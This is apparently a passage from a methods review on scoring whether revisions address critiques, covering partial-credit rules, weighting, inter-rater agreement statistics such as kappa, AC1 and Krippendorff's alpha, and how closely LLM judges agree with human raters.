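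The range of the rating scale also affects how closely models' scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They compared the students' average with the models' average using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group is consistently harsher. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

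Results varied widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. For judging summaries, agreement was only 0.58 on the 0–5 scale and 0.46 on the 0–10 scale. For open-ended conversation, 0–10 was the best of the three scales. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared the scales' ranges rather than how many levels they had. It didn't test yes/no or three-level verdicts. It gives no reason to expect that a judge will assess a point more accurately if it can give finer scores, such as 73 out of 100.

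### Turning verdicts into a score

If point (c) gets the more generous verdict, the drug-trial revision has one yes, one partly and two noes, so its score depends on how much credit a "partly" earns. The table also includes two imaginary revisers, each given a ten-point critique. Reviser X fixes five points fully and none partly, while Reviser Y fixes four fully and four partly.

| Rule | Drug-trial revision | X | Y |
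|---|---|---|---|
| Only full fixes count | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Partly" counts as half | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Partly" counts as yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Every point must be met | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X leads if only full fixes count, and Y leads with half credit. If *w* is the credit for a "partly", Y scores 0.4 + 0.4*w*, which exceeds 0.5 when *w* is above a quarter. The usual value of a half is a convention. *OpenBioRQ* uses it because it is the midpoint of the scale, without tuning it.

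Researchers may use different rules for different purposes, even within one study. Chen and colleagues give a partly covered item half credit in their coverage score but none in their incorporation rate. *Dr.Credit* (2026) scores *ResearchRubrics* with yes/no judgments, though the benchmark's own formula gives half credit. For another benchmark, it uses five levels from 0 to 1. The choice of rule alone can change a system's score by six to eight percentage points, based on figures from Sharma and colleagues.

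Requiring a revision to address every point makes sense when one missed request would make it unusable, but the rule gets harsher as critiques get longer. A model that meets each point 90% of the time, independently of the others, meets all the points of a four-point critique 66% of the time and of a ten-point critique 35% of the time. Judge errors compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of fixed points as unfixed, a perfect revision of ten points passes only 60% of the time.

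Judges sometimes can't give a verdict. Without the trial paper, for example, a careful judge might refuse to say whether the revision states the right sample size. *Autorubric* allows the answer "cannot assess" and lets the user decide how to count it. If (a) gets that answer, the half-credit score is 0.17 when the point is left out, 0.125 when it counts as zero and 0.25 when it counts as half. It is best to report how many points were marked "cannot assess", because leaving them out can raise or lower the rate even when the revision hasn't changed.

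### Weighting the points

So far each point has counted equally, but a false claim that a drug cures is more serious than 20 extra words. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark things a response must have, smaller positive weights mark things that would be nice to have, and negative weights mark faults. With verdicts $m_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights $w_i$, the score is

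$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The sum at the bottom covers only the positive weights, so a perfect response scores 1 and faults pull the score down.

If the cure claim in the drug-trial example has a weight of 5, the sample size 3, the dropouts 2 and the length 1, the revision scores (3 + 0.5) / 11, or 0.32. A revision that only deletes the cure claim scores 5 / 11, or 0.45. Without weights, the first revision would score higher, at 0.375 compared with 0.25.

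It is less clear who should choose the weights. The editor wrote that the summary "has to" be under 100 words and used no such language about the cure claim. Following the editor's emphasis would make length the most important point, which most medical readers would find strange. Still, adherence concerns what the critic asked for, so the critic is the right person to ask, preferably before anyone sees the revision. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes RocketEval, which reweights its yes/no items to produce the final score. Weights tuned to predict overall quality would make an adherence score less accurate, because they would reduce the weight of any request that raters didn't care about.

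Even with well-chosen weights, minor fixes can make up for a serious failure in the overall score. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% may mean dangerous gaps or merely missing polish. Reporting the essential points separately shows which is the case. For the drug-trial summary, the result might be "cure claim still present", followed by the share of the other three points that the revision addressed.

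### Averaging over points or over revisions

A rate over many revisions also requires choosing whether to average the revisions' rates or pool all their points. If one revision meets both points of its critique and another meets three of ten, the average over revisions is (100% + 30%) / 2, or 65%. The rate over all twelve points is 5 / 12, or 42%.

Pooling all requests gives the share that the model met overall, but long critiques dominate the result. Averaging the rates for each critique gives every critic the same influence, but a single point in a short critique then counts for more. Chen and colleagues calculate their rates for each report and then average them. In their main tests, each piece of content feedback targeted one criterion, so both methods give the same result. The results differ when critiques vary in length, as real editors' critiques do.

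Pooling points also makes a study look larger than it is. Ten verdicts on one revision are not independent, since one careless rewrite can miss several points at once. Rao and Callison-Burch had the same problem with chemistry exams, where each student's answer received several verdicts. Showing the judge five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, but they declined to run a significance test that treated the verdicts as independent. For adherence rates, it is safer to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole revisions rather than single points.

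### The case for each kind of verdict

The argument for yes/no verdicts is that they match the editor's decision, which is to accept a summary or send it back. If the journal's limit is 100 words, a summary of 120 words is no more publishable than one of 150. Writing a yes/no question also requires deciding in advance what counts as a fix. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses yes/no checks for the specifics of each task and five graded criteria for broader qualities, then combines the two into one score from 0 to 100.

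But a yes/no question can still have borderline cases. If a revision explains some of the dropouts and not others, a strict rater says "no" and a lenient one says "yes", which counts as complete disagreement. On a graded scale, both might have answered "partly". A yes/no item has to specify beforehand what counts as a "yes", for example by requiring "at least one reason", but its writers can't foresee every partial fix.

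Partial fixes are also common enough to matter. In the *ResearchRubrics* results, the difference between the two scoring rules suggests that roughly 12–16% of the available weight went to criteria that reports met only partially. A developer tracking a model over several rounds would want to see a summary shrink from 150 words to 120 and then to 95, but yes/no verdicts would show no progress until the last step. Graded verdicts can also be converted to yes/no verdicts later, but not the reverse.

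But a judge that sees a change and can't tell what it achieved can easily answer "partly". The revision fixed no part of (b) or (d), but if the judge marks both "partly", the half-credit score rises from 0.375 to 0.625, while the strict score stays at 0.25.

Some problems with partial credit are avoidable. If a request often gets "partly" because it has two parts, it can be split into two points. Length can be reported as a number, since "120 words" is more useful than a verdict. For the remaining points, each item can define "partly" by what the revision must contain, so that an edit in the right place isn't enough to earn partial credit. The results should also give the number of yes, partly and no verdicts next to the score. A reader can't tell from 0.375 alone whether the model fixed one point fully and another partly, or three partly and none fully.

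## How far human raters agree with one another

When two people disagree about whether a revision addressed a point, a judge must contradict one of them. Researchers therefore need to know how often people disagree before comparing a judge with them. Some studies publish only the raters' combined verdict, so readers can't tell how often the raters disagreed.

### When both raters must say yes

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which language models wrote, reviewed and revised papers. The reviewing model scored 22 rejected papers higher after revision, and the researchers wanted to know whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' complaints.

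GPT-5 sorted the issues in the first reviews into 133 that the reviews of the revised papers raised again and 117 that they did not. For each of the 117, GPT-5 extracted the relevant paragraphs from both versions of the paper, and two of the study's co-authors separately judged whether the revision had addressed the issue. Both said yes for 81 issues, and only those counted as improved.

The published rate is 81 out of 174, or 46.55%. The researchers left out 56 of the repeated issues because no edit to the text could have resolved them (for instance, a request for a new baseline experiment). But 133 + 117 − 56 is 194, not 174. The figure of 133 repeated issues may be a typo for 113, which would give exactly 174.

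| Denominator | Issues | Share improved |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the two raters judged | 117 | 69% |
| Total as published | 174 | 47% |
| Total from the stated counts | 194 | 42% |
| All issues, including the 56 | 250 | 32% |

The 69% is too high as an overall rate because GPT-5 had already excluded the issues that came up again. The lower figures count every repeated issue as not improved, although no person checked those issues against the revisions. A reviewing model can easily repeat a complaint that the revision has addressed, so some of these issues may be wrongly counted as not improved.

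Requiring two yeses also lowers the share of points counted as addressed, which reduces false credit but increases false rejection. If each rater wrongly credits 20% of unaddressed points and their errors are independent, the rule wrongly credits only 4%. But if each wrongly rejects 10% of addressed points, the rule wrongly rejects 19%. In practice the raters' errors overlap, so the rule protects against false credit less than it would if they were independent.

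Li and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed. Both raters could have answered no on all of the remaining 36 issues, or they could have disagreed on every one. Raw agreement was therefore between 69% and 100%, and kappa could be anything from slightly below zero to 1.

### Matching review comments to edits

Two studies of real peer review report agreement between raters. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) collected computer science papers with their reviews and revised versions. Two raters went through 42 reviews and picked out 196 comments that stated or implied a request. On ten reviews that both raters read, 88% of the marked passages overlapped. The overlap was lower when measured word by word, at 65%, because the raters included different amounts of the surrounding text.

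One of the study's authors then linked each comment to the edits that responded to it, using the replies that the papers' authors had written to their reviewers. A second rater did the same for 25 comments, and kappa was 0.8. This is high, but the sample is small. If the verdicts were yes or no and evenly split, changing one of the 25 would move kappa by 0.08.

D'Arcy and colleagues found that authors had addressed 78% of the comments. The authors edited the text in response to 43% of comments, and another 7% led to changes that were missing from the extracted text, such as a new figure. They answered the remaining 28% only in their reply to the reviewer. An adherence rate that counted only changes to the paper would therefore be 50%.

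In *Metag*, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied accepted papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They focused on comments where the paper's authors had told the reviewer they were changing the manuscript. Two raters from a pool of eleven reviewed each comment and clicked on the edits that made the promised change. Both raters found at least one such edit for 404 of the 575 comments, neither found any for 59, and only one rater did for the remaining 112.

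The raters agreed on 80.5% of the comments, but the mean kappa was only 0.369. Kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.047 to 0.601, though some of that spread is probably due to chance, since each pair shared only some of the comments. The two raters chose exactly the same edits for 37% of the comments.

Finding a related edit is also an easier test than deciding that the revision addressed the point, because an edit such as the change to "effectively cures" can be related to the point without addressing it.

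### What raters disagree about

Reviewers often don't say what change they want. "Only one dataset was used" may be a request for more experiments or for an admission that the evidence is thin. D'Arcy and colleagues gave a person the comments and the full list of changes, but not the authors' replies, and compared the links the person made between them with the reference links. The person's F1, which falls for both wrong and missed links, was 78.6 on comments that named a clear action and 61.3 on indirect ones. GPT-4, the best model they tested in 2023, also did worse on indirect comments, scoring 28.2 compared with 40.4 on comments that named a clear action.

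Some requests, at the other extreme, leave nothing to interpret. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and its follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), asked models to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence. In the later study, a program checked whether the result exactly matched the target sentence, so this test needed no raters. At the time, only the largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. The test is strict, though, because a revision that removes the right words fails if it also corrects a comma.

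Raters may disagree about whether a partial fix addresses a point. If the revised drug-trial summary says that control patients dropped out "mostly for reasons unrelated to the treatment", one rater may accept this as a reason, while another may say that it only rules out one possible reason.

Replies that argue with the critic are also hard to score. In one of the *ARIES* examples, a reviewer asks whether the authors could train on 5% of the data instead of such a large share, and the authors add that their split is standard, which answers the question without doing what the reviewer hinted at. D'Arcy and colleagues scored such edits for compliance from 1 to 3, where 1 meant disputing the comment, 2 meant meeting its spirit but not the specific request, and 3 meant doing what it asked. Two raters scored the edits for the same ten comments and reached a kappa of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for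 the simpler question of whether an edit promised future work.

Rules that settle such cases in advance make raters more consistent, and the written instructions in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues settle many of them. The rater must answer "no" if the user asked for two things and got one, or if the response only announces a change, as the sentence about dropouts in the drug-trial example does.

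In *ARIES*, comments that led to any edits led to 2.1 on average. In *Metag*, raters had to search an average of more than 900 changes per comment for the relevant edits. A rater who stops after the first plausible edit will often choose a different set from one who reads to the end, and a rater who looks only at the criticised paragraph may find nothing if the fix was made elsewhere.

Showing raters only selected paragraphs narrows their search, but they can still agree on a wrong answer. The raters in *LLM-REVal* saw the paragraphs that GPT-5 had picked out. If the revision fixed the problem elsewhere, both raters would say "no" and their scores would match.

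**Missing expertise.** Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed two raters, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics. The raters could mark a case "unfamiliar" when they lacked the knowledge to judge it, and did so for 16 of 110 revisions of answers with planted errors and 2 of 65 revisions based on real user feedback. The researchers excluded these cases before calculating kappa, so the 0.81 for planted errors covers only the remaining 94 cases.

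Vague complaints are a more likely cause of the kappa of 0.24 on real feedback than missing expertise. Real users often say that something is wrong without saying what, and the raters marked far fewer of these cases unfamiliar. Both kappas appear to compare people with the judge, and the study gives no figure for agreement between the two raters.

The instructions told raters to answer "no" if a revision fixed the point but badly damaged something else. Because the answers were long and covered many fields, raters could not guarantee that a revision had made nothing worse, even on familiar topics. A "yes" therefore means that the rater found the fix and noticed no serious damage. It is more reliable to ask about the fix and the damage separately, and to have someone who knows the subject judge the damage.

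### Kappa when most points are addressed

Suppose two raters judge 100 points. Both say yes to 70 and no to 10. Only the first says yes to 12, and only the second says yes to the other 8. They agree on 80%, the same share as the two raters in the introduction, whose kappa was 0.6.

Here the first rater says yes to 82 points and the second to 78. The agreement expected by chance is 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22, or about 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

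A much lower kappa does not necessarily mean that the raters are less accurate, because kappa also depends on the share of points that the revisions addressed. Two raters who each have a 90% chance of judging any given point correctly, and who err independently, agree on 82% of points. Their kappa is 0.64 if the revisions addressed half of the points, but 0.39 if the revisions addressed 90% of them.

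In *ProReviewer* (2026), two experts checked the evidence behind points in automated peer reviews. On the six papers both labelled, they agreed 95% of the time, but kappa was 0.66, which the researchers attribute to the skewed labels.

The two studies of review comments are hard to compare because they selected different kinds of comments. Sundar and colleagues chose comments that authors had promised to act on, so most verdicts were yes. D'Arcy and colleagues included comments that authors had ignored. A kappa of 0.8 in one study and 0.37 in the other therefore doesn't mean that one group of raters was twice as good as the other.

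The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 that depends less on kappa's assumption about chance. He reasoned that raters guess only on the hard cases, and that a lopsided set of verdicts leaves less room for agreement by guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different value for chance agreement:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

$p_o$ is still the observed agreement, and $\pi$ is the share of yes verdicts averaged over the two raters. In the example, $\pi$ is 0.80, so $p_e$ is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32. AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.71. When verdicts are evenly split, $p_e$ is 0.5 and AC1 equals kappa.

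But AC1 can be far too high. If two raters read nothing and say yes at random to 90% of the points, they would agree on 82% of them. Kappa would be 0, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.78. A high AC1 on a lopsided set therefore doesn't prove that the raters can tell an addressed point from an unaddressed one.

Calculating agreement separately for each verdict shows whether raters agree less often on failures than on fixes, which a single figure hides. In the 70–10–12–8 example, both raters said yes on 70 points, both said no on 10, and they disagreed on the other 20. Of their 160 yes verdicts, 140 (87.5%) matched the other rater's, but only 20 of their 40 no verdicts (50%) did.

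The *Metag* counts are very similar, with an AC1 of 0.71 and agreement of 88% on "yes" and 51% on "no". When one rater found no relevant edit, the other found one about half the time. This is a problem for anyone using such verdicts to look for false credit, because that search depends on the unaddressed points, where the raters disagree most.

### Graded verdicts and missing verdicts

Ordinary kappa treats "yes" against "partly" as seriously as "yes" against "no". Weighted kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced after the original, makes a disagreement count for more when the verdicts are further apart:

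$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of points to which the first rater gave verdict $i$ and the second gave verdict $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is 0 when the verdicts match. The penalty for verdicts one step apart is half the penalty for two steps with *linear* weights, and a quarter with *quadratic* weights.

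Suppose two raters grade 100 points as follows:

| First rater | Second: yes | Second: partly | Second: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Partly | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| No | 1 | 4 | 15 |

The raters agree on 75 of 100 points, differ by one step on 22 and by two steps on 3. Ordinary kappa is 0.56, linear weighted kappa is 0.65 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.73, so reports of weighted kappa should name the weights. Quadratic weights treat a one-step disagreement as minor, which is hard to justify if "yes" ends a revision loop and "partly" continues it.

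Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, also starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the raters' verdicts and shuffled them among the points. In the 70–10–12–8 example, the raters disagree on 20% of points. Shuffling their 160 yeses and 40 noes would produce disagreement on about 32%, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.38. This is almost the same as kappa, so alpha doesn't solve the problem of skewed verdicts either.

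Alpha works with any number of raters, with graded verdicts, and with missing verdicts, so it suits studies where raters can answer "unfamiliar". If three people share the work and one of them skips the medical questions, the remaining verdicts still count wherever at least two people judged the same point. But alpha doesn't account for how the skipped verdicts would have turned out, and if raters skip the hardest points, it will be too high.

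The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. In *ProReviewer*, raters agreed more on a review's grounding (0.68) than on its verifiability (0.43) when agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The order reversed with the average quadratically weighted kappa between pairs of raters, which was 0.50 for grounding and 0.66 for verifiability. One possible reason is that raters often differed on verifiability by only one step.

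| Verdicts | What to report |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, fairly evenly split | Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa |
| Yes/no, mostly one answer | Agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, with kappa and AC1 |
| Yes, partly, no | Exact agreement and weighted kappa, with the weights named |
| More than two raters, or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha and the number of missing verdicts |

For two raters, the full table of counts is better still, because readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

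### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Most uses of a score need one verdict per point, so raters usually resolve their disagreements through adjudication, in which they discuss the points where they differ or a third person decides. Any measure of agreement has to use the verdicts from before adjudication, because afterwards each point has only one verdict.

*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that work on visual software, reports the agreement between two reviewers before adjudication. Both reviewers labelled the same 32 records of agents at work. Adjudication then covered 110 labels on which they differed and changed 17 of the first reviewer's. The first reviewer may have been right most of the time, but an adjudicator who knows which label is already in place may also be reluctant to change it. It is therefore better to show the adjudicator only the evidence for each label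 and hide who gave it.

Discussion can also improve the instructions before the main labelling begins. In *Re3* (2024), six master's students labelled the intent behind edits to documents. They agreed poorly at first, so they discussed their disagreements and common mistakes and then labelled the same set again. Any improvement would partly reflect their memory of the discussion. In *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), a study of revised student essays, three experts practised on one set of essays and then measured their agreement on five new ones, which is a fairer test. Each expert then labelled about a third of the essays alone, so most of the final labels come from a single reader.

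Sundar and colleagues kept an edit only if both raters had chosen it. This left 349 of the 404 comments for which both raters had found an edit. For most of the other 55, the raters presumably chose different edits. The resulting data are cleaner but leave out many of the hard cases, and a judge gets no credit for finding a valid edit that only one rater chose.

Some disagreements are worth keeping, because when a point is vague, adjudication replaces two reasonable readings with the adjudicator's own. *CUA-SWE* keeps "unknown" as a label, separate from "not observed", and many of its reviewers' disagreements were about which of the two applied. Forcing a yes or no would have hidden what those disagreements show about the evidence.

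The simplest way to show disagreement between raters is to report a range. In *Metag*, the share of comments with a matching edit is 70% if both raters must find one and 90% if one rater is enough. Adjudication would produce a single figure in between, but scoring by two new raters would still produce the 20-point gap.

How to resolve a disagreement between raters depends on why they disagree. If one rater overlooked a fix on another page, showing them the page resolves it. If neither knows enough medicine, an expert should decide. But if they disagree about whether "reasons unrelated to the treatment" explains why control patients dropped out, the best person to ask is the editor who requested the explanation. If the editor isn't available, the result can record that one of the two raters accepted the explanation. Counting the point as "partly addressed" would be a mistake, because neither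 rater said that.

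## How closely model judges match human verdicts

Most published adherence rates are based on thousands of verdicts given only by a language model. When researchers check a sample by hand, agreement ranges from about 50% to well over 90%. Agreement depends on the judge model, what it has to decide, which verdicts the researchers chose to check, and how much the human checkers agree with one another.

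### Following the instruction and getting it right

In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2025), six language models revised 258 paragraphs from scientific papers, each under two different instructions. Ten researchers read 1,548 pairs of revisions and noted whether each revision had addressed the instruction, whether it was acceptable, and which of the two they would rather put in their own paper. The five model judges, which ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, are now old.

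In the 530 pairs where only one revision followed the instruction, the judges picked that revision 82.1% of the time on average. Random answers matched people on about a third of all pairs. The judges did worse than simple similarity metrics in the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable. These metrics measure how much wording a revision shares with the version the paper's authors wrote. No method did well in the 575 pairs where both revisions were acceptable and people just preferred one.

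Across all pairs, the model judges matched human verdicts 56.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.247. Agreement between people was also limited. When two people read the same pairs, kappa was 0.54 on whether a revision had followed the instruction and 0.33 on which revision they preferred.

The judges did best on the question that matters for adherence. Similarity metrics can't replace them, because most of those metrics were highest for unedited paragraphs, which normally have an adherence rate of zero. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, unedited paragraphs scored 78.3 out of 100 and the best of the six models scored 69.5.

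The 82.1% may still overstate how closely model judges match human verdicts. One of the six models, CoEdIT-XL, mostly corrected grammar and typos, and people preferred its version only about 3% of the time. Each model appeared in roughly a third of the pairs, so about 516 pairs compared CoEdIT-XL with a model that did more. Many of the 530 easy pairs were probably among these, and a judge could get them right by noticing which paragraph had hardly changed. Choosing between a summary that deletes the cure claim and one that says "effectively cures" would be harder.

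The judges matched people's preferences less closely on requests to delete an idea. Two of the similarity metrics did at least as well as the judges on these requests, because the authors' own version showed what to delete.

An older study is closer to adherence scoring, because it scored each revision against the feedback the writer had received. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Young Students’ Writing Revisions*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 two drafts of each of 600 essays by pupils aged 10 to 12. A program had told the pupils how to improve their use of evidence. The scale ran from 0 for no attempt to follow the feedback, through 1 for an attempt that improved nothing, to 3 for a substantive improvement.

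GPT-4 gave the same score as the human rater on 52% of the essays, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60. Pairs of human raters agreed on 82–83% of the 90 essays that two people scored, with a weighted kappa of 0.74–0.75. Adding a successful revision and the rater's reasons to the prompt raised GPT-4's exact agreement to 54.5%. With that prompt, the results varied by type of feedback:

| What the feedback asked for | Same score as the rater | Weighted kappa |
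|---|---|---|
| More evidence, and more specific evidence | 66% | 0.77 |
| More detail about the evidence, and some explanation | 50% | 0.54 |
| An explanation that connects the evidence to the argument | 53% | 0.54 |

GPT-4 agreed with people most when the feedback asked for something a reader can find in the text. On requests for more evidence, its kappa was about as high as the human raters', although the human figures cover all three kinds of feedback. In the drug-trial example, point (a), about sample size, resembles the first row of the table, while point (d), about the reasons for dropping out, is closer to the last.

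GPT-4 also tended to score toward the middle of the scale. On the two more demanding kinds of feedback, it often gave some credit to pupils who, according to the rater, had not tried to follow the feedback. Where the rater gave a 3, it tended to give less. For example, one pupil explained better how money could improve people's health and added new evidence about pollution. The rater gave this revision a 3, and GPT-4 gave it a 2. The scale measures both adherence and improvement, so the difference may only reflect disagreement about how much better the essay had become.

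GPT-4 is long out of date, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar weakness. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it matched human verdicts far less closely on real users' complaints than on planted errors.

### Which verdicts the researchers checked

Chen and colleagues checked their judge, an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1-mini, on 30 rubric items that it had marked as satisfied in the first report and broken in the revision. Two of the paper's authors rated whether they agreed with each of the judge's 60 judgements, one per report for each item, giving half credit for partial agreement. Agreement was 95.0% for the first reports, 96.7% for the revisions and 95.8% overall, or 57.5 out of 60.

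This is a fairly demanding sample for checking the break rate. A judge that errs at random will sometimes mark an item as satisfied in one report and missing in the next when nothing has changed. Such mistakes should be more common among supposed breaks than among verdicts in general, but the raters found few.

But the raters were reacting to the judge's verdict, and accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. The sample also contains no items that the judge marked as preserved in the revision, so it can't be used to estimate how many real breaks the judge missed.

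The check provides even less evidence about the incorporation rate, which depends on the opposite change, from incomplete to complete. The sample contained no such items, so that rate has no comparable check for false credit. A suitable check would include some items that changed from incomplete to complete and some that stayed incomplete, and would hide the judge's verdicts from the raters.

The sample also can't show whether the judge treats revised text differently from original text. Every verdict on a first report was "satisfied" and every verdict on a revision was "broken", so any effect of revised text can't be separated from the effect of the verdict. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the similar figures for the two reports that the judge treats both kinds of text the same.

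*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested a much newer judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, and did hide its verdicts. The task is related to adherence scoring. A language model predicts what edit a user will ask for next, and the judge decides whether the prediction amounts to the same edit as the real request. The judge works from a list of the real request's separate requirements and accepts a prediction only if it meets all of them. It votes three times, and the majority verdict counts.

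One annotator read 100 cases, half of which the judge had accepted, and agreed with the judge on 93 (kappa 0.86). This is strong agreement on a task that involves splitting a request into points and checking each one. But the judge compared two short requests, which is easier than searching a long revision for a fix.

The share of real matches the judge finds also depends on the sample's even split between accepted and rejected cases. The annotator confirmed 46 of the 50 accepted cases and 47 of the 50 rejected ones, so the judge found 46 of the 49 real matches in the sample, or 94%. If the judge instead accepted only 200 of 1,000 cases and kept the same error rate within each group, 184 of the accepted cases and 48 of the 800 rejected ones would be real matches. The judge would then find 184 of 232 real matches, or 79%, even though its accepted cases would be as reliable as before.

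A split among the three votes gives some warning of a mistake. When the votes were unanimous, the annotator agreed with the judge on 91 of 96 cases, or 95%. When they split two to one, the annotator agreed on two of four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and its 95% confidence interval is 15% to 85%.

Sending split votes to a person is still sensible, but here it would have caught only two of the seven disagreements with the annotator, because the judge's three votes were unanimous on the other five. Over the whole benchmark, 98.8% of single votes matched the majority, so a judge can be far more consistent with itself than with a person.

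Kikuta also compared a language model with the annotator on whether a user's message was a clear edit request. They agreed on only 77% of 150 messages, with a kappa of 0.41. In 28 of the 35 disagreements, the model rejected a message that the annotator found clear. A judge allowed to set aside unclear requests before scoring could therefore remove many that a person would have scored, and agreement on the remaining verdicts could still be high.

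### When the judge answers a different question

A model judge can match people fairly well without answering the question in its prompt. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight datasets in which people had rated texts on 34 criteria, such as fluency and logical correctness. Each judge received three versions of the task. One asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 to 5, another named the criterion, and the most detailed also defined the criterion and described each score.

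The correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's scores and people's was 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.469 when it gave the full description. When the prompt didn't mention the criterion, the correlation was still 0.414, almost nine tenths of the highest value.

One explanation is that the judge gives its general impression whatever the prompt asks. But people's ratings on different criteria also overlap, because a clear, well-organised text tends to do well on several at once. A general impression will therefore match many human ratings even if the judge can follow a narrower question. An average correlation can't separate these explanations. The instructions clearly did matter for some criteria. On harmlessness, the correlation across judges was 0.49 with the general prompt, 0.75 with the criterion named and 0.93 with the full description.

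Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without prompting a model for a judgment, using *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. On criteria about the writing itself, perplexity predicted people's ratings at least as well as prompted judges did, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.44.

For logical correctness, however, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, while Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 reached only 0.34 and 0.33. The weaker models gave high scores to most answers, including wrong ones.

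The same could happen with adherence. If the drug-trial summary reads smoothly but still contains "effectively cures", a judge that goes by general quality will wrongly credit it with addressing the critique. The judge will look accurate as long as the better revisions are also the ones that follow the critique.

To control for this kind of error, Kikuta gave the judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, five predicted requests from a different conversation. It found a match in only 2% of cases, so it was not accepting requests just because they sounded sensible. Five stock requests, such as "Make it shorter and more concise", matched 11% of the time, which is plausible because users do ask for such things.

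The same control would work for adherence. A researcher can pair a revision with a point from an unrelated critique and measure how often the judge marks the point as addressed. Because unrelated points are easy to reject, a researcher can also include revisions with a single fix undone and everything else unchanged.

More guidance doesn't always bring a model judge's scores closer to human ones. When Li and colleagues rewrote their rubric as the sequence of decisions that human raters make, GPT-4's exact agreement with the raters fell from 54.5% to 36.3%. Giving every essay a 1, the most common human score, would have achieved 35.8%, though GPT-4's weighted kappa of 0.46 shows that its scores were not random. Prompts worked better when they described concrete patterns, such as a pupil repeating evidence from the first draft when the feedback asked for new evidence.

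Jourdan and colleagues also found that showing their judges the version the paper's authors had written did not improve agreement with people. Agreement was 56.4% without it and 56.3% with it, even though the same text provided useful information for similarity metrics.

### Whether a judge can stand in for a rater

Researchers often calculate the kappa between a model judge and the majority verdict of several human raters, then compare it with the kappa between two individual raters. This comparison favours the judge because a majority verdict removes many individual mistakes and is therefore easier to match than one person's verdicts.

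The *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares a model judge with each human rater in turn. It leaves out one rater and checks whether the judge or that rater better matches the remaining raters. The *winning rate* is the share of raters that the judge beats, and a judge passes if its winning rate is above 0.5. A tolerance allows the judge to win a comparison even if it is slightly behind the rater.

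Suppose three raters and a judge each give verdicts on 100 points:

| Rater left out | Rater's match with the other two | Judge's match with the same two | Judge wins, no tolerance | Judge wins, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 86% | 79% | No | Yes |
| Rater 2 | 81% | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 3 | 87% | 76% | No | No |

Without a tolerance, the judge beats one rater in three and fails. If it may trail by up to ten percentage points, it beats two in three and passes. (This leaves out the allowance for chance, which a real test needs.)

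Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) used the test in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* before having a language model do their labelling. The task was to sort comments on student essays into seven types, such as praise, mistakes and requests for more detail, and involved no revisions. Three people labelled 100 comments. The researchers say the test needs at least 75 items and three people.

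They chose a Gemini Flash model, which the paper calls version 2.0 in one place and version 3 in another. Its results depended on how many examples the prompt contained:

| Setting | Kappa with the human majority | Winning rate, tolerance 0.1 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10 examples | 0.77 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Gemini, 7 examples | 0.75 | 0.33 | No |

Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. By the usual comparison, Gemini did better than people in both settings, but the test shows that with seven examples it was a worse substitute for two of the three raters than its kappa suggests.

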